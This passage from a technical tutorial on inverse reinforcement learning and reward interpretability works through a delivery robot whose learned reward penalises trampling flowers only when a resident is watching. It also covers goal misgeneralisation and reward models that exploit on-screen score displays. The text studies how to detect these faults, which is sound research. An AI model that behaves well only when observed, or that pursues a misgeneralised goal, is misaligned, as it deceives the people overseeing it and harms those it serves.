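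If an action has different outcome probabilities in the new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof relies on letting the reward vary freely with the outcome of each step. A reward function built from the robot's three features is much more constrained, because landing in the flowers must carry the same penalty at the corner as on the shortcut.

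Cao and colleagues count what remains open when the reward depends only on the state and the action. For an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model with temperature $\lambda$, the investigator can choose any value $v(s)$ for every state. Exactly one reward function then produces both the observed policy and those values:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

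With 400 states and four actions, the reward has 1,600 entries. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 1,200 in total, which leaves 400 numbers free. Setting these to 0 gives $\lambda\log\pi$, which is just the policy written as a reward. The adversarial method had the same result before Fu and colleagues split its learned function into a reward term and a shaping term.

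### Runs with and without somebody in the yard

The features cut the number of unknowns in the robot's reward to a handful, but the recordings do not settle even these. In the maximum-entropy example, the runs with somebody in the yard fixed only one combination:

$$(\text{flower penalty}) - 2 \times (\text{step cost}) = 2$$

The empty-yard runs gave −2 for the same combination. If the step cost is the same in both yards, subtracting one equation from the other removes it, so the flower penalty differs by 4 between an occupied yard and an empty one. This answers the residents' main question without estimating the step cost, although the size of each penalty still depends on it.

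| Step cost | Flower penalty, somebody in the yard | Flower penalty, empty yard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

With a step cost of 0.5, the robot would receive a bonus for trampling flowers in an empty yard. With a step cost of 3, it would receive a substantial penalty for trampling them but take the shortcut anyway to save time.

Another possible explanation is that the flower penalty is 4 in both yards, but the step cost rises from 1 to 3 when nobody is there. This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 6 = −2, as recorded. The designers would then have to look for a fault in how the system penalises time, and the damage log could be fine.

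### Several environments and discount factors

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh separate differences between reward functions that an experiment could expose from differences in representation, such as overall scale, which they consider superficial. Watching the agent in more environments can resolve the first kind.

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments or two discount factors can fix the reward up to a constant, but their theorem has a condition that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn that condition into a calculation that needs only the dynamics and the discount factors. Each environment gives the formula for $R(s,a)$ above, with its own policy and its own unknown values. The reward is the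 same in both, so subtracting one formula from the other leaves linear equations in which only the values are unknown. For a robot with 400 states and four actions, there are 1,600 equations and 800 unknowns. The two sets of recordings fix the reward up to a constant exactly when 799 of the equations are independent.

In a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes went in an unintended direction, two levels of randomness were enough to narrow down the reward, and so were two discount factors. When the dynamics are estimates, small errors can make dependent equations look independent, so Rolland and colleagues also give a margin that the calculation must exceed.

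The delivery robot can never reach 799, because residents come and go whatever it does. Suppose its reward included a bonus for every moment that somebody is in the yard, both before and after the delivery. The robot would collect the same bonus whatever it did, so the bonus would not affect its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state contains a variable that changes independently of the agent, the full reward cannot be identified from any number of environments.

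Failing to identify the reward often does no harm. In a grid with changing wind, researchers never identified the reward, but watching agents under four wind patterns gave them enough information to train an optimal policy for a new pattern. Restricting the reward to known features also helps. In a model of a company's investment decisions, where the company cannot influence its productivity, two environments supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments determined the weights exactly.

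### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

These theorems also require the right model of how the agent turns rewards into choices. The investigator uses this model to pick a reward function whose predicted policy matches the data. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) treat a wrong model as harmless if the chosen function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

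This test does not detect a wrong temperature. The robot in the earlier example has a temperature of 2, a step cost of 1 and a flower penalty of 6. An investigator who assumes a temperature of 1 would calculate a step cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 3 from runs with the ordinary path and runs with the fence. Both are half their true size, so no ranking changes. The real error, a penalty of 4 instead of 6, arises only if the investigator also assumes a step cost of 1.

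Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an investigator to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a robot follows the residents' own reward but discounts by a factor of 0.8 per step. The two routes are then almost tied, and the robot takes the path 49% of the time. An investigator who assumes no discounting and a penalty of 1 per step concludes that the flower penalty is about 2, half its true value. Adding the runs with the fence does not reveal the mistake, because the estimated flower penalty is still about twice the step penalty.

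Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), earlier identifiability results all assume exponential discounting, which shrinks rewards by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that people discount differently. For a trained agent, the investigator can often look up the discount factor in the training settings.

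They should also check what the robot was able to do. If the gate to the path is too narrow for the robot, taking the shortcut is not evidence of how its reward function values the flowers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes about which options were available were catastrophic in some cases.

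### Why simplicity cannot separate goals from planning errors

If the investigator does not know how the agent plans, they could try to infer the planning method together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what goes wrong. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They had people in mind, but the construction works for any policy. All of these pairs fit the delivery robot perfectly:

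| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route | $10d - 4fw - 1$ |
| Picks the worst route | $-10d + 4fw + 1$ |
| Ignores the reward and does what the robot does | 0 everywhere |
| Looks only at the reward for the next action | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |

Observing the robot in more environments does not help, because each pair can account for its behaviour in all of them. Whatever policy someone adopts to serve the unknown reward, its regret will be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

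The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few more lines of code. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
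2. Given the policy, a few lines are enough to build either of the last two pairs in the table. These absurd pairs are therefore about as short as a fitting pair can be.
3. A few lines also turn any pair into its opposite, so a sensible reward and its negative come out about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair contains more information than the policy, because it also records which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. It is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones.

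The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, although defining "reasonable" is an open problem. The fourth is a conjecture about human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, where irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planning would need to specify the strength of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

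Most replies accept the theorem and add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann propose "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's mistakes. Skalse and Abate report on two other attempts. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) used models of bias from psychology and found that a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved.

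The argument is probably weaker for trained agents than for people. An investigator who knows that the robot was trained with PPO also knows that training favoured actions with higher returns under the training reward. Such training would be unlikely to produce a robot that perfectly pursues the opposite of what it wants. Step 4 is also weaker if the agent plans well, since there are few mistakes to record. The shortest description of the robot's policy across many different yards would probably be a standard planning routine plus a few coefficients. The planner paired with a reward of 0 would then still contain the 4 for the flower bed. These points don't prove that the agent pursues the training reward itself.

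### Goals that coincide in training

The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues are a practical case of the same ambiguity. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same event, so only levels where the coin had been moved could show which goal the agents had learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent can generalise badly from a reward that was itself wrong. For example, a delivery robot could have a faulty damage log and also have trained only on weekdays. Repairing the log would correct the reward but not the gap in training.

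*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which goal an agent learns when several coincide in training. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in small mazes. An agent trained to reach a red cross could learn to look for red things, crosses or only red crosses. Twelve agents trained on one goal object, and another 96 trained in two stages, with a second goal object that in a few cases was the same as the first. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

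If an agent acts as though each object had a fixed reward, one score for each of the 24 objects should be enough to predict its choices in all 276 pairs. Its choice rates should also be consistent across pairs. For example, if it chooses A over B in 73% of runs and B over C in 73%, it should choose A over C in 88%. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the rest, the scores were 89.73% accurate at predicting which object the agent would reach more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that a reward function can describe such agents outside their training mazes, even though nothing in training required their preferences to be consistent. It is weaker evidence about the size of the rewards, because the test only measures whether the scores predicted the preferred object.

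Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Preferences learned in the first stage persisted through the second, even when the second goal was unrelated. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new one less, so swapping the order of the stages could change its final preferences. An investigator who looks up only the most recent training reward can therefore miss a goal from an earlier stage. Brown and Young also report that they can predict these preferences well by simulating how a few numbers representing the agent's goals change during training. So far, they have shown this only in mazes.

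### Tasks that no step reward expresses

An investigator may also be looking for a reward function that does not exist. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some tasks, no reward based on the current state and action makes the desired policies optimal. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge such a result and note that inverse reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by assuming the agent maximises some reward.

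A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries and can pass each time on the left or the right of a sandpit. The residents don't mind which side it uses, as long as it is the same side both times, so that children can play on the other. The state does not record the side of the first delivery. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for left and right on the first delivery, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ those on the second. Both consistent plans would have to beat both mixed ones, but

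$$(l_1 + l_2) + (r_1 + r_2) = (l_1 + r_2) + (r_1 + l_2)$$

The two good plans together earn the same total reward as the two bad ones, so the good plans cannot both earn more than the bad ones. Adding the side of the first delivery to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then penalise a change of side.

Now suppose the robot has a memory and follows the residents' rule, going left twice in half of the runs and right twice in the other half. An investigator who leaves the memory out of the state sees an even split on each delivery and recovers a reward with no preference between left and right. Under that reward, the robot should go once each way in half of the runs, but it never does so in the recordings. Comparing the predictions with whole trajectories rather than only single choices reveals the missing variable.

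### Choosing new test situations

A good first step is to vary whatever stayed constant in training or in the recordings, such as the position of the coin or the presence of a resident, because candidate rewards are most likely to differ when these change. The regret-based methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* choose training levels where the agent falls far short of the best achievable return. An investigator can use the same criterion to find the tests where a wrong goal would lose the most return.

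A test separates two candidates only if they predict clearly different frequencies. The robot's behaviour in an empty yard could mean either that it has no flower penalty or that it has the usual penalty of 4 and a step cost of 3. Adding the fence, which lengthens the path to five ordinary steps, is a poor way to decide between these explanations. The robot would take the path in 1.8% of runs under the first and 0.03% under the second. Even if the first were true, there would be about a one-in-six chance of not seeing the robot take the path in 100 runs. Opening a gate that shortens the path to two ordinary steps works much better. The path then scores 1 point less than the shortcut if there is no flower penalty and 1 point more if the step cost is 3, so the robot would take it in 27% of runs under the first explanation and 73% under the second. Twenty runs would nearly always be enough to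 tell which is right.

With many candidates, an investigator can choose each test to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Amin and Singh prove that a greedy procedure, which picks the best next environment without planning further ahead, does nearly as well as the best possible set of environments. If the investigator can build any environment, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a fixed number of tests. The investigator can also use Rolland and colleagues' calculation to show in advance that a third environment would add nothing to the first two, in which case any reward that fits the first two already gives an optimal policy for the third.

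The most robust tests find the point at which the robot takes two routes equally often. The routes' returns are then equal at any temperature, so the investigator does not have to assume one. In each of the following tests, they change the length of the path until the robot chooses each option equally often. In the last test, the robot can end the episode without delivering, at a charging dock one step from the start, so the reward for a delivery no longer cancels when the two returns are compared.

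| Test | Ordinary steps on the path at the tie | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Path or shortcut, somebody in the yard | 5 | The flower penalty equals 4 step costs |
| Path or shortcut, empty yard | 1 | There is no flower penalty |
| Path or dock, flower bed fenced off | 10 | A delivery is worth 10 step costs |

With one step cost as the unit, these results give $10d - 4fw - 1$, which is the training reward, including the 10 that could not be determined from the earlier recordings. Because the first and last tests take place with somebody in the yard, the investigator still has to assume that a delivery is worth as much when nobody is there, or check by running the dock test in an empty yard.

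## Explaining the reward given to a single situation

The formula $10d - 4fw - 1$ explains almost everything about the delivery robot's reward. A reward model that scores camera images is harder to explain, because it may have millions of weights and nobody can read a rule off them. A local explanation covers one step and shows which inputs account for the reward there. The methods in this section must query the reward function, so they work on a reward model or a recovered reward, but not directly on an agent.

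This section explains the reward for the step that would trouble the residents. The robot is in the flower bed, the yard is empty and no hand-over takes place, so $f=1$, $w=0$ and $d=0$. The training reward is −1, but the residents would expect −5. The explanation assumes that the investigator can query the reward function but does not know its formula.

### Counterfactual inputs

The most direct method is to change an input by hand and query the reward function again. The altered input, called a counterfactual, need not be a situation that could occur. Changing $f$ to take the robot out of the flowers leaves the reward at −1, while putting somebody in the yard lowers it to −5.

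The penalty applies only when somebody is in the yard and the robot is on the flowers. These two queries alone suggest that the reward function penalises having somebody in the yard and ignores flowers. A third query, with somebody in the yard and the robot on the path, returns −1, which shows that both conditions are needed. No single change from the original step could have revealed this. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million combinations, so the investigator needs some idea of which ones to try. Michaud and colleagues therefore recommend finding hypotheses with saliency maps, which mark the inputs that affect the output most, and testing them with counterfactual inputs, which give more detail but take longer to construct.

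### Gradients and blurring

The simplest saliency map is the raw gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes when each input changes very slightly. For the robot's reward, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial d} = 10, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial f} = -4w, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial w} = -4f$$

In the example of the flowers in an empty yard, the gradient values are 10, 0 and −4. The largest is for the hand-over, even though no hand-over happened. A gradient measures what would change the reward, which can differ from what produced it.

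Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network, however many inputs there are, but the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. A network might replace $w$ with a smooth switch such as $1/(1+e^{-20(w-0.5)})$, which stays near 0 until $w$ approaches 0.5 and then rises quickly to 1. The derivative of the reward with respect to $w$ in the empty yard would then be about −0.004, although putting somebody in the yard would still lower the reward by 4.

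A single pixel in a photograph rarely matters on its own, so occlusion blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes, producing a heat map. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is, or about how it is moving if the input contains several frames. If the robot's reward model used an overhead camera, blurring out a resident would raise the reward in the flower bed from −5 to −1, provided the model treats the blurred yard as empty. An empty yard has no resident to blur out, so the heat map would be blank, even though the resident's absence is why the penalty is small. The investigator would have to paste a resident into the picture to find that out.

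Michaud and colleagues suggest raw gradients when the inputs are largely independent, as in a small grid where each square is one pixel. They suggest occlusion for large images, with a blur about the size of the objects that matter. Several more elaborate methods, including Shapley values, performed poorly on their reward models.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the function near one input by a simple model, usually a weighted sum. The investigator generates altered versions $z$ of the input, queries the reward for each and gives each a weight $k(z)$ that shrinks with its distance from the original. The coefficients $b$ are then the ones that minimise the weighted squared error:

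$$\sum_z k(z)\Big(R(z) - b_0 - \sum_i b_i z_i\Big)^2$$

With $d$ fixed at 0, there are only four versions of the situation in which to query the robot's reward, one for each combination of $f$ and $w$. The original version gets a weight of 1, and each changed feature multiplies the weight by 0.1. For the robot in the flowers in an empty yard, the fit gives −0.36 for $f$ and −3.64 for $w$, close to the true effects of 0 and −4. If all four versions have equal weight, both coefficients become −2. An investigator would then conclude that the flowers lower the reward by 2 in the empty yard, where they have no effect.

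So the answer depends on how wide a neighbourhood the weights cover, and no single width is right for every function. A poor fit gives some warning. With equal weights, the weighted sum accounts for only two thirds of the variance in the four rewards, because no weighted sum can reproduce the product $fw$. LIME suits cases where the investigator can query the function but not differentiate it, and where a few meaningful features describe the input. Saulières counts it among the methods that researchers carried over from classifiers to reinforcement learning agents. Russell and Santos applied it to reward functions in 2019 and compared the features that matter for one state with those that matter over all states.

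### Shapley values

When somebody is in the yard, the penalty requires both $f$ and $w$. Removing either one restores all 4 points, so adding the two effects would count the penalty twice. Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players, split the penalty between $f$ and $w$ instead. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties make a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a third of the credit.

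For a reward function, the players are the features. The investigator starts from a baseline input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the reward changes at each switch. The order matters, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all orders. Written with sets instead of orders, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

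Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(C)$ is the reward when only the features in $C$ have their actual values.

The reward is −5 when the robot is in the flowers ($f=1$) and somebody is present ($w=1$), and −1 at the baseline $f=w=0$, so there is a difference of −4 to divide between $f$ and $w$. If $f$ switches to 1 first, the reward doesn't change until $w$ switches too, so $w$ gets the whole −4. If $w$ switches first, $f$ gets it. Averaged over the two orders, each gets −2. The residents' own reward would give −4 to $f$ and 0 to $w$, so the nonzero share for $w$ shows that the reward model depends on whether the robot is being watched.

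This table compares three methods for the robot in the flower bed, with LIME using the weight of 0.1 per change.

| Method | $f$, empty yard | $w$, empty yard | $f$, somebody present | $w$, somebody present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| LIME | −0.36 | −3.64 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| Shapley, baseline $f=w=0$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four conditions. The shares add up to the difference between the situation's reward and the baseline. A feature that never changes the reward gets nothing, and two features with identical effects get equal shares. If the reward is a weighted sum of other functions, a feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those functions.

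The conditions do not specify what to compare with. *XAI-Units*, a 2025 collection of tests for explanation methods, notes that most attribution methods work relative to a baseline input. In the empty yard, the baseline $f=w=0$ has the same reward as the step being explained, so both shares are 0 and the explanation does not reveal the fault. Comparing with a robot on the path in an occupied yard gives −2 for $f$ and +2 for $w$, which shows that the flowers lower the reward and the absence of witnesses cancels that loss.

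Many researchers average over plausible values of the missing features instead of using a fixed baseline. Beechey and colleagues mostly average over the values that tend to occur together with the known ones. This method can give credit to a feature that the function never uses. Suppose the yard is empty for half of the recorded first steps, and the robot always takes the shortcut then and the path otherwise. Under the residents' reward, the average first step earns −3 and a step into the flowers earns −5. Because the robot steps into the flowers exactly when the yard is empty, $f$ and $w$ each receive −1. An investigator would wrongly suspect that the reward depends on $w$.

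Averaging over the missing features as if they were independent avoids this false alarm, giving −2 to $f$ and 0 to $w$. This method evaluates the reward function on combinations of features that the robot never produces, such as trampling in front of a resident. The fault shows in these combinations, so this method is usually better for checking a reward function. But a neural network may never have seen such inputs in training, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

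The other limit is computation, since the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead of computing them for each state. Their method relies on Shapley values also being the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. The problem is much like LIME's, but the weights depend on the size of each subset, and the shares must add up to the features' combined effect. Neither of the two features in the occupied yard has any effect alone, so the squared error grows as either share moves away from 0. Because the shares must add up to −4, the error is smallest when each is −2.

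### The missing goal block

Michaud and colleagues discovered in two stages that their grid reward model gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible. They had trained the model on an expert policy's trajectories, and its inputs were 11 by 11 greyscale images of the grid before and after each step.

A model that followed the true rule would need both images, the first to find the goal block and the second to check whether the agent had covered it. But the gradients were far larger for the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed the model's rule from this difference and tested the guess with three hand-made steps.

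| Hand-made step | True reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent covers one of two goal blocks | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent covers one of many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The gradients showed where the model was sensitive, but many rules use only the second image, so the researchers still had to think of the right one.

In the grid with goal blocks in both corners, the model gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Reaching a goal was therefore still the best thing to do, which probably explains why the wrong rule did no harm there. But Michaud and colleagues write that if the grid contained an object that removed all goal blocks when touched, the model would reward the agent for going to that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward.

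### The score display in Seaquest

The same researchers also trained reward models for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, again using the true rewards. Each model received the four latest frames and had to output 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the occlusion maps most consistently highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they highlighted the score display at the top of the screen.

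Seaquest updates the displayed score when the reward is given, so the model only has to detect that some pixels have changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late for the model to use. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the Breakout model's outputs did not change, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. The occlusion maps had correctly shown which model depended on the display. The researchers advise anyone testing reward learning on Atari games to remove the score, since real tasks rarely display the reward on the screen.

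They then trained PPO policies on the true rewards and on the reward models' outputs for 10 million steps, and measured each policy by the true score. All the reward models had learned from images that included the display.

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
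| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Without the display, the return of the policy trained with the Seaquest reward model fell by 24%. The return fell by 37% for the Breakout model, even though that model ignored the display. These results don't show that a reward model transfers worse when it depends on the display. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, by 47% in Seaquest. Either the display helped the policies or the results vary a lot between runs, and the table doesn't include a measure of that variation. It is hard to conclude more than that training with the noisy Seaquest model still produced a useful policy.

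### Why a salient feature may not affect the policy

An agent's choices depend only on how the returns of its options compare, but attribution methods treat every change in the reward as important. A feature can therefore stand out most in a saliency map without affecting any choice.

Potential shaping is one cause. With the earlier potential of 5 on the flower bed, a local explanation of the step into it attributes +1 to the flowers under the residents' own reward. An explanation of that one step cannot show that the robot's routes stay the same.

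A feature that the agent cannot influence has the same effect. For example, the bonus for somebody being in the yard would give $w$ a large share of many rewards. Changing the size of a penalty can also leave the agent's choice the same. In an occupied yard, the path returns 6 and the shortcut returns 8 minus the flower penalty, so the robot prefers the path whether the penalty is 4 or 40. Raising the penalty from 1.9 to 2.1 switches the robot from the shortcut to the path, but hardly changes any saliency map.

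Beechey and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour and explaining its return. In their example, a car follows a road sign at a junction where both turnings are equally long. The sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect the length of its journey, so it should be credited in an explanation of the car's behaviour but not of its return. To explain why the delivery robot takes one route over the other, an investigator can attribute the difference in return between the two routes instead of the reward for one step. That difference changes sign with $w$ under the training reward, but not under the residents' reward.

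### Counterfactual trajectories

Wehner and colleagues (2024) build explanations from such comparisons. A counterfactual trajectory explanation shows part of the agent's trajectory, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward per step for each. In their example, a car earns an average of 4 by driving straight ahead and would have earned 2 by swerving towards the other lane. Someone might guess from this that the reward function penalises swerving. Both trajectories use only moves that the environment allows, whereas a hand-edited state may be impossible to reach.

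There are far too many alternatives to show them all, so Wehner and colleagues collected six criteria for good counterfactuals from earlier work on explanation and adapted them to trajectories.

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the two trajectories |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and objects |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown |
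| State importance | Starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | Alternatives that score well under the reward function |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

Each pair's score is a weighted sum of the six. Nobody knows which weights suit a given audience, so the researchers try many sets and keep the one that audience learns most from.

Their main search method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves. It takes each state of the original trajectory as a possible starting point and does the following:

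1. Pick a promising branch among the alternatives explored so far and add one new action to it.
2. Continue with random actions until the episode ends or the search chooses to stop.
3. Score the resulting pair and update the estimates for the actions that led to it.
4. After ten such trials, commit to the best next action and repeat from there.

The explanation is the pair with the highest score over all starting points. A faster method makes three deviations from the original and then follows the trained policy. It took 5.5 seconds per explanation, compared with 14.9 for the tree search.

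Wehner and colleagues tested both methods in one gridworld, a burning building where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They used adversarial IRL to learn a reward function from 1,000 expert trajectories and generated explanations of it. In place of the human audience, they used a neural network. They trained it on 800 pairs, described by 46 handmade features such as the average distance from an object, and then had it predict the rewards of unseen trajectories.

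The network learned most from the tree search and much less from random pairs. But its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation. The researchers suggest that there may have been too few examples, that the 46 features may have lost information, or that the pairs may not have covered enough situations. The learned reward was also noisy, often giving different values to situations that looked alike. Validity mattered most for how much the network learned, while favouring short trajectories hardly helped or even hurt. People might well need short trajectories, because they can only keep track of a few differences at once. The experiment included no people and covered only one reward function.

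The tree search compares stretches of equal length, so it can miss an important reward that comes later. In the delivery robot example, with somebody in the yard, the shortcut takes two steps and averages 2 per step under the training reward, while the first two steps of the path average −1. The shortcut looks better, although the path has the higher return once the robot reaches the door. The tree search's trajectories averaged only 2.76 steps, so an investigator should check whether an important reward comes just after the cut.

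*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far been tested only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

### From a saliency map to a tested claim

Researchers often treat a saliency map as an explanation in itself. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

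Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new image. Blurring, by contrast, can produce an image the game would never show, and the network's output for such an image may mean little. In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them. The saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which fitted a popular belief that agents learn to aim for it. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, its strength varied with the tunnel's position, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlighting.

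The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000 or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, but the score's salience followed nearly the same course each time, so it gave little indication of how the agent used the score. The third test checked the researchers' impression that enemies became more salient as they came closer. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their salience. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might have learned, but that any explanation needs separate evidence.

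Their remedy is to write each claim so that it could turn out false, stating what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour follows. For the delivery robot's reward model, the claim might be that the resident in the picture is salient because the model penalises trampling only when someone is present, which leads the robot to trample in empty yards. The investigator can then move the resident to another corner. If the penalty disappears, the model was responding to a person in one particular place, and $w$ is the wrong feature.

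More recent experiments support the same caution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that play Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and the agents use its position to work out where the ball is. Importance maps for these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The maps correctly show that the opponent's paddle matters, but they cannot show what the agents use it for. To expose such shortcuts, the researchers built variations of the games, including a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Every kind of agent they tested scored significantly lower on variations of 17 games than on the originals, even though most of the variations were simpler.

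Attribution can also be applied to the components inside a reward model, but a component's contribution may not show how much the reward depends on it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two models that score chatbots' answers. The reward in such a model is the sum of its layers' contributions, so it can be divided among them exactly. Nadaf also replaced a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measured how far the reward moved. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and this change in reward averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. In one comparison, the largest contribution came from a component in the last layer, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing a component in the first layer moved the reward most. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a late component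 but not for an early one. These figures rest on only three pairs of answers per model, and replacing activity can put a network into states that no real input would produce.

All such tests face the basic difficulty that nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari console in a form that allows gradients, so that researchers can compare attributions with a mechanism they know completely. The rebuilt console matches the reference emulator on all 64 games tested, but the paper has so far demonstrated the idea only on the link from joystick to screen. The known mechanism is also that of the console, not of any agent playing on it.

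For reward functions, an investigator can easily run a similar check by trying an attribution method on a formula such as $10d - 4fw - 1$ before using it on a reward model. A network trained on that formula would be a less reliable check because, as the missing goal block showed, a model can match the true rewards throughout training and still have learned a different rule.

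## Summarising a reward function with a surrogate decision tree

A surrogate decision tree summarises the whole reward function, so a resident can learn how the delivery robot's reward works in general without reading many local explanations and finding the pattern alone. The tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about a step, such as whether the robot handed over the parcel, with an estimated reward at the end of each branch. The investigator fits it to the outputs of a reward model or a recovered reward, and people read the tree instead of the original. Fidelity measures how closely the tree reproduces the original's outputs on a stated set of cases.

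Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree matches the function it imitates, and recommends always reporting the tree's error. But a tree that accounts for 93% of the variance in the robot's reward can still leave out the reward function's only fault.

### Growing the tree

1. Collect a sample of steps, either from recorded runs or by listing combinations of features.
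2. Query the reward function for each step.
3. Try every available yes-or-no question and divide the sample by the one that reduces the squared error most.
4. Do the same within each part, until the rewards in a part are equal or too few steps remain.
5. Prune the branches that add little accuracy.
6. Compare the tree's outputs with the reward function's on steps that the fitting did not use.
7. Read each branch from top to bottom as a rule.

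The tree outputs the average reward $\bar R_N$ of the steps in each final group $N$, called a leaf. The squared error of a group is

$$E(N)=\sum_{i\in N}(R_i-\bar R_N)^2$$

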